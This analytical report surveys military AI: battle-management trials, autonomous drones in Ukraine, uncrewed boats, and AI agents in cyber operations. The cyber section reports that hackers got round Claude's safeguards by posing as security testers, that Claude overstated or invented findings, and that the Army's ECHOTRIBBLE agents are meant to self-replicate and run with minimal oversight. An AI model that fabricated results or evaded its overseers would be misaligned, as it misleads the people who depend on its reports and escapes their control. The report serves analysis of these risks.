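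DASH 2, an experiment in the summer of 2025, covered matching a weapon to a known target. Six company teams and one military team first watched crews do this by hand, then built tools to help. The final demonstrations compared people working alone with people using the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the tools produced recommendations in under ten seconds and were about as accurate as people. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

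A Space Force general on the team gave a less enthusiastic account to The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the operators produced three in 16 minutes, but not all of the software's options were viable. For example, it chose an infrared-guided weapon for a target under cloud. Ten options is also only about three times as many as three, far below the official "30 times more", though the two accounts may describe different tools or tests. Either way, 6,000 solutions come to 300 for each problem, which is more than an officer would read during an air battle.

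In September 2025, DASH 3 moved on to whole courses of action and added British personnel. The problems included rerouting aircraft whose base had been damaged and protecting a Navy ship adrift without power. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports that people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while the AI tools took under a minute. Assessors considered 48 per cent of the human courses of action viable and tactically valid, compared with 97 per cent of those from the best AI tool.

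The computers were plainly faster, but the big gap in validity is harder to interpret, for reasons that the officer in charge, Colonel John Ohlund, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave people unfamiliar problems, about 20 pages of new reading and constant time pressure. Most of them knew only air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. The company behind the winning tool had cleaned up all the data and rewritten the briefing material so that its software could process it. The comparison also sets the 97 per cent scored by the best of several tools against a typical result for people.

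DASH 3 shows that a well-prepared tool can beat stressed people at unfamiliar problems. This result is useful because such problems are common in war. But in war, nobody will have tidied the data beforehand. The simulation in DASH 3 also could not fully include the effects of weather, so human operators had to enter them by hand. Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use. A lieutenant who took part called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions", good enough to start from.

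Generating courses of action is also only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. In May 2026, a larger trial called MASH joined three of these steps: identifying what is out there, matching it to available forces and generating courses of action. Different companies built the three tools, and an orchestrator from the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them, as DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes. One captain said the team could now finish five or six taskings in the 50 minutes to an hour that one used to take. This is one user's impression, as the Air Force was still analysing the data.

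| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, 2025 | Match a weapon to a target | About 16 minutes, 3 options | About 8 seconds, 10 options | Officially on a par with people |
| DASH 3, 2025 | Produce courses of action | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 97% for the best tool, 48% for people |
| MASH, 2026 | Three linked steps | One tasking in 50–60 minutes | Five or six in the same time | Analysis under way |

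Errors can multiply across a chain of steps. If each step is right 97 per cent of the time, the errors are independent and nobody catches them, a chain of three steps comes out right about 91 per cent of the time, and a chain of 13 about 67 per cent. Real steps are not independent, and people do catch errors, but a good score on one step still does not guarantee a good plan.

### Ammunition and air tasking

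Most headquarters decisions are about supplies, schedules and movement. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco examine two such cases in detail, both of them proposals for tools that do not exist yet.

Faster targeting uses up artillery ammunition sooner, so supply can become the new bottleneck. Planners have to forecast demand, find out how much each unit has left, write the order and work out how to deliver the ammunition. Units' stock reports are known for being incomplete and inaccurate, and staff do much of the coordination by voice, email and chat. Maven already holds the list of coming targets, which gives it a forecast of demand. If it also had stock levels and a live map of usable routes, it could continuously update a draft order for a commander to send.

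The second case is the air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process behind each day's air missions. Planners choose targets, match them to weapons and aircraft, then arrange crews, escorts, tankers, radio frequencies and call signs. They lock the target list 36 hours before the day of the missions begins, because a late addition forces changes throughout the plan. This repeatedly frustrated General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a first-hand account.

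Staff still do much of the work in spreadsheets and slides, and different headquarters hold different versions of them. If staff move a building to the no-strike list while another office is using last night's file, aircraft may bomb the building. Shared data would remove that danger. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect software to do the scheduling well, since delivery companies solve a similar problem every day. Scheduling could take a few hours instead of 12 to 18, with most of that time spent on human review. The two would leave the choice of weapons and the tactical planning to experienced people.

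That last recommendation is somewhat at odds with the results of DASH 2, where software matched people at choosing weapons. The cloud error suggests a reason for the caution. But software could learn to check the weather fairly easily, and this boundary may well move.

Their main finding is that data is a bigger obstacle than software, because so much of it sits in individual units' own files. Harper reports that Stanley made a similar admission in September 2026, saying the Pentagon is "really good" at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply data well enough to prepare for a war of 90 or 180 days. An agent that ran an operation for months would depend on that data.

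A faster cycle could give officers more time to examine each plan, or it could let commanders demand three plans in the time of one. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list pressure to cut both time and people among the risks. Pentagon officials' celebration of strike counts suggests they would favour producing more plans over examining each one longer.

### Does better prediction give better decisions?

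Cooper said that AI tools let leaders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". The best-known argument against taking this for granted is in *Prediction and Judgment*, a 2022 article in *International Security* by Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology.

Some researchers treat AI as a way to make prediction easier, where prediction means using available information to fill in what is missing. A model can predict that a shape in an image is a missile launcher. To act on this, a commander also needs good data behind the prediction, and judgment about what matters and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Economists would call data and judgment complements to prediction. They become more valuable as prediction gets easier, just as people want more sugar when coffee gets cheaper.

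The case for automation therefore depends on how good the data is and whether the aim is clear and agreed. If both conditions hold, a machine can take over the decision. Scheduling tanker aircraft comes close to meeting them. If the data is good but people disagree about the aim, or the aim shifts, machines can predict while people decide. If the aim is clear but the data is poor, the danger is premature automation, because the machine will act in the wrong place with high confidence. If neither condition holds, people have to do both the predicting and the deciding.

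Lavender shows the difference between prediction and judgment. If the reported figure is right, about one name in ten on its list was wrong. Whether an army may kill people from such a list is a judgment that greater accuracy would affect but not settle. Choosing the score above which a person counts as a militant is also a judgment, and lowering that score makes the list longer without any change to the software.

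The Iran war fits Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument in two ways. American forces could find and strike targets faster than ever, but their leaders still had to judge which strikes would end the war. Goldfarb and Lindsay also expected data and judgment to become targets. In the first days of the war, Iranian drones and missiles struck at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, according to Stanley. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) likewise concludes that AI does not reduce the need for human judgment.

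Evidence on civilian harm is more limited but supports the same conclusion. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), a study of early Maven use in Somalia for the monitoring group Airwars, finds that civilian harm rose when the United States introduced the system, and finds no evidence that the system reduced it. Other aspects of the campaign may have changed at the same time, so the rise alone does not show that Maven caused the additional harm, but it does count against the assumption that better detection automatically protects civilians.

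Goldfarb and Lindsay also expect armies that adopt AI to become more complex, since someone has to manage the data and supply the judgment. This conflicts with the hope for smaller staffs described in the previous section. The record so far is mixed. A targeting cell shrank from 2,000 people to 20, but the number of people using Maven doubled in about eight months.

The strongest objection is that their picture of AI is out of date. They wrote before ChatGPT, about systems that classify and forecast, and some of what they called judgment is now done by agents. When Maven ranks targets by strategic importance, whether a radar matters more than a bridge depends on the purpose of the campaign. If the officer does not set the weights, the ranking rests on the model's own assumptions. The DASH 3 tools weighed risk against fuel and time. A tool that narrows 300 solutions to the three a commander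 will read has to make many more such trade-offs.

This reply seems right about the intermediate judgments but much weaker about the aim. A model can infer that a commander who wants the strait open probably cares more about mines than about fishing permits. It has no standing to decide how many deaths an open strait is worth, though it may in effect decide this if nobody specifies an answer. Goldfarb and Lindsay are then still correct that judgment has become more valuable, but that does not ensure that people will exercise it.

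Much depends on whether anyone compares the judgments with their results. Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that the biggest risk is failing to check the answer afterwards. Maven already processes damage reports after a strike, so a wrong assumption behind a target can also affect the assessment of the strike.

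## Which physical operations do autonomous machines already carry out?

Armed forces already have machines that complete attacks, shoot down drones and cross oceans without a person steering them. Machines that fight act alone for seconds or minutes, occasionally for an hour, while those that run for months mostly carry sensors. Most combat evidence comes from Ukraine and Russia, where heavy jamming gives both armies a reason to build drones that can continue without a pilot.

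### How a drone finishes an attack without its pilot

The typical weapon is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small aircraft carrying explosives that a pilot steers through its camera. It depends on a radio link, which jamming or hills can block. A satellite connection only partly solves the problem. El HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo* reports that the Hornet, an attack drone with a Starlink terminal, can lose its satellite connection during a steep dive. Pilots therefore often lose contact just before impact.

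With target lock, a computer on the drone handles that last stretch. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test near Kyiv of a drone from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

1. The pilot flies the drone to the area and searches for a target on a video screen.
2. The pilot selects an object. The computer stores its appearance, and a red flash on the screen confirms the lock.
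3. The computer finds the object again in each new image from the camera, even if it moves.
4. The drone corrects its course towards the object until impact. This covers about the last 500 metres.

In the test, an employee drove the target, a dilapidated car, along a dirt road, and the pilot let go of the control stick after step two. The last two steps don't need a radio link, so jamming can't stop them. People still search for and choose the target. In the terms of the first section, the machine now carries out the action and does a little of the analysis.

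The company The Fourth Law has a five-step plan for greater autonomy. Ukraine's Arms Monitor lists the steps as final guidance, automatic bombing, autonomous search and destroy, navigation without satellites, and automatic take-off and landing. Only final guidance was in serial production when the company described the plan. DroneXL (2026) argues that the gap between final guidance and autonomous search and destroy is much more than an engineering detail. This seems right because, although both rely on image recognition, no person has looked at the target in autonomous search and destroy.

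### How well it works, and how common it is

The most quoted hit rates come from *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) based on dozens of interviews. It reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone attacks from around 10–20 per cent to around 70–80 per cent, so crews needed one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

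These figures are consistent with each other. If each drone independently succeeds with probability *p*, a crew needs 1/*p* drones on average for one success, which is five to ten drones at the old rates and fewer than one and a half at the new ones.

However, the rates come from people who use or make the drones, and no controlled trial supports them. CSIS also notes that a success can mean landing within a "reasonable radius" of the target. The Fourth Law's chief executive claimed a smaller gain, that the company's module made strikes two to four times as effective (Hubina, *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones*, 2025). RBC-Ukraine reports that the first ten launches in an early trial of that module all hit. This is encouraging, but ten launches are not much data, since a module with a true hit rate of 74 per cent would still hit all ten times in about one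 trial in twenty.

The technology has spread quickly. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a per cent of the nearly two million drones it built that year. By October 2025 final guidance was standard practice across its FPV fleet, according to DroneXL, and a guidance module cost around $70. *Germany Finances 50,000 US-Ukrainian FPV Drones for Ukraine* (Chiu, 2026) reports that Germany agreed in July 2026 to pay for 50,000 more drones with such software. There is no public count of how many strikes use target lock, and no comparable hit rate for 2026.

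Automation also lets soldiers fly these drones with less training. CSIS found that they could learn the autonomous modes in 30 minutes to a day, whereas manual flying had taken many hours of practice. For an army short of people, the shorter training may matter as much as the hit rate.

### When the machine picks the target

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises a New York Times investigation of the attack. Ukrainian investigators believe that an operator had programmed the drone, a Molniya, to fly to that petrol station. As the drone approached, its software searched for a type of object it had been trained to recognise, probably a propane tank, and steered the drone towards it.

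The investigators found that the drones in the attack had cameras but no antennas for a pilot's signals, and that none of the group of about six was transmitting. The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, which cost a few hundred dollars. One computer was unencrypted, so experts could examine stored images of the terrain and code that listed target types.

The missing antenna is weak evidence by itself, because a drone on a preprogrammed route wouldn't need one either, as Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes. The code is much better evidence, but the people who read it were Ukrainian, and the published photographs show other drones from the attacks, not the one that killed the three. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS said that, if the findings are confirmed, this is the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

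This division of labour resembles the Harpy's, but the Harpy targets military radars, whereas this drone targeted propane tanks, which stand where people buy fuel. The drone had no radio link, so nobody could have called it off. It missed its target after failing to steer around a building next to the petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone*.

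A second Russian drone, the V2U, appears to do the same thing more routinely. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, from April 2026, judges that Russia has "likely" used it in combat as a fully autonomous system. It can fly for up to an hour at 60 km/h and carries a 2.9-kilogram warhead, according to Trench Art's *Russia's New V2U A.I. Drone Hunts Ukraine's Best Weapons*. Two earlier assessments are now out of date, at least for Russia. CSIS had found no real autonomy on the battlefield a year before its 2026 report, though that study looked mainly at Ukraine's systems. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, wrote that drones with machine vision could not yet distinguish targets by themselves.

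Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian government adviser on electronic warfare, thinks Russia has overtaken Ukraine in AI-controlled drones. According to Gwara Media (2026), he also expects the Shahed, Russia's main long-range attack drone, to eventually use AI to identify targets.

Reports differ on whether Ukraine's drones choose their own targets. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who is now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, told Business Insider that all systems now in the field keep people substantially involved, especially in choosing targets. But Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that drones in Ukraine are increasingly able to choose targets when jamming prevents human control, and Meduza reports that Ukraine is testing such systems in Crimea. These accounts may all be true if the tests are small. The sources may also disagree about what counts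 as choosing a target, since a pilot who sends a drone to a known truck park has already made part of that choice.

The risk grows with distance. DroneXL reports that Ukraine deliberately keeps people in charge of choosing targets for its long-range drones because the drones spend hours over civilian areas. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* gives the example of a drone that flies 200 kilometres by itself, develops an error on the way and threatens civilians or its own side.

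Russia has also tried to keep drones connected to their operators over long distances. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes long-range attack drones that use cameras and mesh networks, in which drones relay signals for one another, to make precise strikes on Kyiv. If relays keep working that deep inside Ukraine, Russia will have less need for machines that choose targets.

### Interceptors and gun turrets

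The case for removing human approval is easiest to make in defence against drones, because the targets are flying weapons that leave little time to respond and may arrive by the dozen. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor is designed to find and destroy incoming drones without a person approving each interception, according to an opinion article in The Cipher Brief. People set the rules beforehand and supervise, and each interceptor acts alone for one short flight. The Octopus therefore works much like the Phalanx gun, except that it flies.

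Many interceptors are less independent than that. When a Ukrainian air-defence unit used one in May 2026, an operator flew it remotely through a system called Hornet Vision, according to Magyar Nemzet's *Pillanatok alatt változik a front* (2026). More than a dozen robotic gun turrets near Kyiv use AI and computer vision against jet-powered drones. They fire clouds of shrapnel into the drones' path on the final approach, according to NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026).

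A turret can stay at its post far longer than an interceptor can stay in the air, but its decisions don't build on each other as they would have to in a month-long defence. People decide where to put the turrets and when to move them. Lidovky.cz's *Ukrajina sestřelila rekordní počet ruských dronů, dosah těch svých výrazně zvýšila* reports that Ukraine has set up a new air force command to expand its interceptor force. Allocating interceptors across a country is much closer to what an autonomous operational system would do.

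### Swarms

A swarm is a group of drones that communicate, make decisions and adapt together. In 2025 CSIS found that Ukraine had run only small experiments with swarms. Russia's V2U drones have gone somewhat further. CSIS's study of Russia reports that they coordinate using visual markings, which would let them follow one another without a radio signal that an enemy could jam. Frontliner's *How Russia’s approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* says that a V2U can coordinate with dozens of other drones.

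Flying as a group is the easier part of swarming. A more capable swarm would also share out targets, notice losses and send replacements, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the V2U does any of this. The silent group of about six drones at Zaporizhzhia might have been cooperating, or the drones might just have had similar instructions. Either way, the group could operate by itself only as long as its batteries lasted, which is about an hour for the V2U.

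### The robots that held a position for 45 days

In late 2025, armed Ukrainian ground robots held front-line positions in place of infantry for 45 days in a row, the longest robotic combat operation on record. Ukrainian officials called it a first in modern warfare, but the operation's length alone does not show that the robots acted autonomously.

But according to The Cipher Brief, people operated the robots remotely from safe locations throughout and had to reload them every 48 hours, which means about 22 reloads. The operators probably made decisions at short intervals whenever there was fighting. The robots showed that a machine can take a soldier's place in a trench for weeks while people decide how to defend it, but not that it can make those decisions itself for that long.

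In December 2024, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones cleared mines and fired on Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with no infantry present. People steered all of the machines. More recently, Ukrainian marines used an aerial drone to carry an explosive robot across the Dnipro and destroy a Russian drone crew's position, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Pulls Off First-of-Its-Kind Drone Assault Across Dnipro*.

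Ground robots have lagged behind aircraft because they must cross mud, ditches, wire and rubble, while the air is mostly empty. CSIS found in 2025 that Ukrainian companies had barely explored autonomous navigation for ground vehicles.

### What Scout AI's test can show

The American start-up Scout AI has demonstrated something much closer to an autonomous operational system, though only for a few minutes. Jacobs's *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests* describes how it worked.

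A person typed a command into Scout's orchestrator, Fury. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) planned the mission and divided it up. Smaller models, with around 10 billion parameters, ran on an off-road vehicle and on the drones it carried. Each acted as a separate agent and sent commands to the software that drove or flew its machine. The vehicle drove to a set point and launched the drones, which searched for the target, an unarmed truck. Software then cleared one drone to detonate its charge on impact, and the drone destroyed the truck without real-time human intervention.

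The test used the architecture from the strait example with real explosives. It shows that general-purpose models can turn a short order into a plan, pass parts of it to other models and carry out a physical attack. This is a real advance over older weapons, which followed scripts that engineers had written for one task.

The demonstration is very weak evidence of reliability. A system that fails half the time has an even chance of passing a single demonstration, and Scout chose the place, the target and the moment. Jacobs mentions no jamming, decoys or civilians. The mission was also too short for errors to build up over days. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, supports this kind of work but warns that it is hard to verify that such models behave reliably and securely. Scout estimated that the system needed at least another year of development before deployment.

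### Uncrewed combat aircraft and long-endurance boats

Larger aircraft can fly for hours. The US Air Force's first two uncrewed fighter designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in August and October 2025 and are meant to accompany crewed fighters. Software flies them, while a person assigns tasks and decides whether to use weapons. In December 2025 an Australian MQ-28, a similar aircraft, shot down a target drone with an air-to-air missile while working with a crewed fighter and a radar aircraft.

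Software can also do some of the hardest flying. In 2023 the Air Force and the research agency DARPA had AI fly a modified F-16 in mock dogfights against a crewed one, with safety pilots on board. But a dogfight lasts only minutes, so these tests are not evidence that AI can run an air campaign.

Autonomous machines can operate for much longer at sea. In 2019 a Saildrone, a small wind-driven research vessel with solar-powered instruments, sailed around Antarctica in 196 days. People on shore set its waypoints, and the vessel navigated between them on its own. The US Navy's Sea Hunter, a much larger diesel-powered vessel, sailed from San Diego to Pearl Harbor and back in a voyage that began in 2018. Its builder, Leidos, said that people boarded only briefly, to check its electrical and propulsion systems.

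Uncrewed boats can watch the sea for months, but they can't do much to stop a ship from towing them away. In 2022 Iranian ships twice seized Saildrones that the US Navy was using for surveillance, and American warships had to intervene to get them back.

Sea drones used in combat have so far relied on people. CBS News' *American-made technology guiding Ukraine's strikes into Russia* describes an attack on a gas field in the Black Sea. Drones extended the navy's reach, but human operators watched the feed from an American V-BAT reconnaissance aircraft, spotted Russian soldiers on a rig and called in a fleet of sea drones.

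| System | Time it acts alone | What the machine does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPV drone with target lock | Seconds, over the last 500 m | Tracks the target and flies into it | Find and choose the target |
| Molniya at Zaporizhzhia, as investigators describe it | One flight | Navigates, picks the object, attacks | Choose the site and the types of target |
| V2U | Up to an hour | Navigates, selects targets, attacks | Prepare and launch it |
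| Octopus interceptor | One short flight | Finds and destroys drones | Set rules and supervise |
| Ukraine's ground robots | Little or no time, in a 45-day operation | Follow remote commands | Steer, fire and reload |
| Scout AI's test | Minutes | Plans, delegates, searches, attacks | Give the order |
| Uncrewed fighters | Hours | Fly and keep position | Assign tasks and decide on weapons |
| Saildrone | Days or weeks between new waypoints | Sails and records data | Set the route |

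### An American command for autonomous warfare

Armed forces are reorganising around these machines before most of them can do much alone. On 30 September 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed a US Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters. A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set it up. Vincent reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) that a memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for initial operational capability, when the command can start doing part of its job. The Pentagon plans to send President Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027.

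Sources disagree about whether Congress has to approve the command. Vincent writes that a new combatant command needs authorisation in law. The National Law Review says the president can create one under existing law and notify Congress within 60 days, as Trump did with Space Command in 2019. That precedent makes the second view more convincing for the command itself. The Senate would still have to confirm the commander, and the special powers over budgets and purchasing that Hegseth wants may need legislation. The memo says the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

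The Senate Armed Services Committee has a parallel plan. Section 917 of its fiscal 2027 defence bill would authorise a Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command with its own budget line, career fields and authority to run operational tests, but with less power over purchasing. In early October, only the Senate's version of the bill contained the provision.

The new command's approved mission is to build and sustain uncrewed forces that "deliver persistent combat power". Much of that work is buying drones cheaply, repairing them and training people to use them, whether or not the drones make decisions. The command's name can mislead because officials often use "autonomous" for anything without a crew. CSIS noticed the same usage in Ukraine.

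The Army's guidance of 1 October calls for autonomous artillery, combat vehicles, supply boats and obstacle-breaching machines to be fielded faster, by the 2028 fiscal year. The boats look achievable, given what Sea Hunter did years ago. Breaching looks harder because it means clearing a path through mines and wire under fire, and at Lyptsi people still had to steer the robots that cleared mines.

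### What keeps machines from lasting

Power is the most basic constraint. A reusable drone with the V2U's endurance of one hour and speed of 60 km/h could watch a spot 20 kilometres from its base for only 20 minutes per flight, because it would spend the other 40 minutes flying there and back. Keeping one drone there all day would take 72 flights, or 720 over ten days. Each flight would need a fresh battery, and some of the drones would break or crash.

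Autonomous machines also run out of ammunition. Ukraine's robots needed reloading every two days, and an attack drone is destroyed when it strikes, so a campaign that relies on attack drones needs a steady supply of new ones. Maintenance matters more for larger vehicles, which are too expensive to discard. Weather interferes with sensors as well as flight, and CSIS lists malfunctions in harsh conditions as one reason Ukraine has moved towards autonomy in small steps.

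Jamming is an unusual constraint because it also encourages militaries to develop autonomy. A drone that needs no link can keep operating when jammed, but without a link it can't receive a correction, a new map or an order to stop. Some drones replace satellite navigation by comparing camera images with stored maps, which works less well over ground that looks the same everywhere or that shelling has changed since the map was made. CSIS found that recognition software needs constant updates from the battlefield because enemies keep changing their camouflage and decoys. A machine out of contact for a month would be relying on month-old data about what targets look like.

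These limits make it implausible for now that a robot force could operate alone for months, at least in combat. They are less of an obstacle to an autonomous operational system, because no single machine has to last. An agent on a headquarters computer could run the 720 flights, decide where each drone goes and order the batteries. The operation would still depend on soldiers to plug the batteries in, but they might have no say in any of its decisions. Automatic take-off, landing and charging would gradually reduce the soldiers' work too.

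## What changes in cyber operations, where software can do the whole task?

Limits such as battery life and ammunition stop robots from operating for long, but they hardly apply to software inside a computer network. There, one AI system can already decide on an operation and carry it out. State-linked hackers have run campaigns in which AI agents did most of the work, and the US Army is developing agents for both defence and attack.

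### Why deciding and acting merge here first

When Maven proposes a target, someone still has to fire at it, because the software can't. An agent working in a computer network can carry out the action itself. It can list the files on a server with one command and delete them with another, sending both through the same tool. A person approves the action first only if someone has deliberately built in that step.

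A hacking agent can run for as long as its host computer has power. Its designer may deliberately keep contact with the operator rare, because messages to the operator can reveal the intrusion and some target networks have no outside connection. Drone makers also prepare for lost contact, but they do so because enemies jam the link.

### Campaigns in which agents did most of the work

The first well-documented case dates from September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how hackers used the company's Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology firms, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They got round Claude's safeguards by pretending to be security testers. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group "with high confidence". A Chinese embassy spokesman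 called this "unfounded speculation", according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work in cyberattacks carried out over several days. Mint's *Chinese hackers used Anthropic’s AI to automate cyberattacks* reports that as many as four intrusions succeeded, and that people stepped in a handful of times to tell Claude to continue, stop or check a result. The percentage doesn't reflect how important each piece of work was, and those few human decisions could still have ended an intrusion.

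According to TAG24's *Tech giant Anthropic reveals Chinese state hackers deployed AI for autonomous attacks*, Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by reporting passwords that didn't work. A false password wastes some of a spy's time, but the same kind of error would matter far more in an agent deciding which server belongs to the enemy.

In July 2026, hackers attacked Taiwanese government agencies using both manual work and AI agents. The Israeli security company Dream said that a team of agents had spent four days stealing passwords and personnel records from an Asian government, which the Financial Times identified as Taiwan's. Taiwan's digital ministry said the attack came from overseas but didn't name a state. The Straits Times' *Taiwan says it was targeted in AI-driven hacking campaign in July* quotes the security researcher Cris Thomas, who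 warned against exaggerating the agents' power because a person still had to choose the victim.

A Russian-linked campaign targeted Ukrainian and European government bodies, diplomats, defence organisations and drone manufacturers. Anthropic (2026) reports that the group's AI workflow automatically rebuilt its software when security products detected it. In most of the operations in the report, agents did or coordinated the hacking, while people set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole. LBC's *Fake faces, stolen secrets and online lies* reports that the security company TrendAI found no evidence of Russian campaigns running entirely without human supervision.

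By the autumn, several state-linked groups were using ARTEX, a free, open-source framework for penetration testing, which means attacking a network to find its weaknesses, normally with the owner's permission. The operator sets a goal, and AI agents plan and carry out the steps. Microsoft says a Chinese state-aligned group, Storm-0940, used it against hundreds of organisations in fields such as defence, energy and semiconductors. Singh's *Chinese-linked hackers use AI to compromise firms globally* (2026) reports that most attempts failed, but some gave the group privileged access to a victim's cloud systems in less than three hours. Microsoft has since seen other Chinese and North Korean groups use ARTEX, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026). One of them is Salt Typhoon, which had earlier broken into at least eight American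 telecommunications companies.

In the most recent and least certain case, the New York Times reported on 4 December 2026 that hackers tied to China were suspected of using ARTEX to breach several US agencies, including systems at the CIA and FBI. The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* notes that China denied the allegation and that Reuters could not verify the report. Gulf News' *US agency breaches raise alarm* adds that the CIA system was unclassified and that investigators have not yet established whether the hackers obtained anything particularly sensitive.

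| Operation | Suspected sponsor | Human part | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code campaign, September 2025 | China | A handful of decisions | Up to four intrusions among about 30 targets |
| Taiwanese agencies, July 2026 | Not named | Some manual work | Stolen passwords and personnel records |
| Campaign against Ukrainian and European bodies, reported September 2026 | Russia | Setting targets, reviewing stolen data | More than 20 organisations targeted |
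| Storm-0940, from September 2026 | China | "Little needed", according to Microsoft | Mostly failures, some fast access to cloud systems |
| US agencies, reported December 2026 | China | Unknown | Breaches, of unclear impact |

Humans seem to be doing less of the work in cyber operations. In September 2026 Google's threat analysts had not yet seen attackers use fully autonomous systems against real targets. Two months later they reported AI frameworks finding and exploiting weaknesses "without a human in the loop for the first time", according to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026). Their evidence came from one exposed server that held notes in Russian. Whoever ran it appeared to be interested in French websites, but nothing showed that a state was involved. The finding covers a stage of an intrusion, so it doesn't establish that an agent chose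 its own victims or ran a long campaign.

All these operations appear to have been spying or theft, and the agents' known working times range from minutes to days. One reason for these short times may be that agents are easy to detect. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre says that current frameworks "trade stealth for speed", interacting with almost everything they find. This suits a raid on hundreds of organisations, but an agent meant to stay in one network for months would have to be much harder to detect.

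### The Army's supervised agents

In April 2026, US Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of its adversaries, set up a team of about eight to ten people, Task Force Lexington, to build agents for particular jobs. By August it had 17 groups of agents searching the military network for intruders every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. It has since also planned an entire Cyber Protection Team made up of agents.

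The command is widening its agents' autonomy one task at a time. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October that staff watch the agents work, retrain them after mistakes and consider whether a person should still check each task. The plan covers attacking networks as well as running and defending them. MeriTalk (2026) quotes Eubank as saying that, for now, "all work" has a human in the loop.

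Eubank also said that each machine team checks in with its human team daily. If that is the main check, people are *on* the loop for most of the work, because an agent can take many steps in a day. Eubank may have meant that people also approve the important steps.

None of the agents had strayed by October, which Eubank credited to a "tight framework", according to The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*. This result is encouraging, but it is limited evidence for loosening the framework because it does not show how the agents would behave without it.

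The Army's Project Griffin is meant to let AI agents respond to intrusions. It follows an exercise in which technology companies helped the Army consider how to respond to thousands of autonomous attacks at once. According to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*, the Army received 108 submissions and chose Amazon Web Services and World Wide Technology for a $2.6 million pilot. The system would read data from the Army's network sensors and act within limits that people set. It could take actions ranging from temporarily blocking a connection to repairing a weakness.

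DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* lists several requirements for controlling the agents: an audit trail of every action, adjustable thresholds for how confident the system must be before it acts, an "undo" function, and a master switch to stop pending actions within seconds.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The Army also has an offensive programme, codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed its aims, based on documents that Army Cyber Command circulated to possible contractors. The documents describe agents that move through computer systems on their own, "identifying and neutralizing" targets. Neutralising means disabling a target temporarily or permanently, or deleting it from the system.

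Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* quotes the project's web page, which requires the agent to "operate with minimal human oversight". The agent should work on isolated networks, copy itself to other devices, report back as little as possible and destroy itself when it has finished. Operators can set triggers in advance to determine what it attacks and where.

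These triggers are mission limits that resemble the Harpy's stored library of enemy radars. But the Harpy makes one flight and attacks one radar, whereas an ECHOTRIBBLE agent could encounter computers that nobody had anticipated, and each copy would have to apply the triggers again. Stealth also conflicts with supervision, because every progress report or request for approval is a transmission that the enemy might notice.

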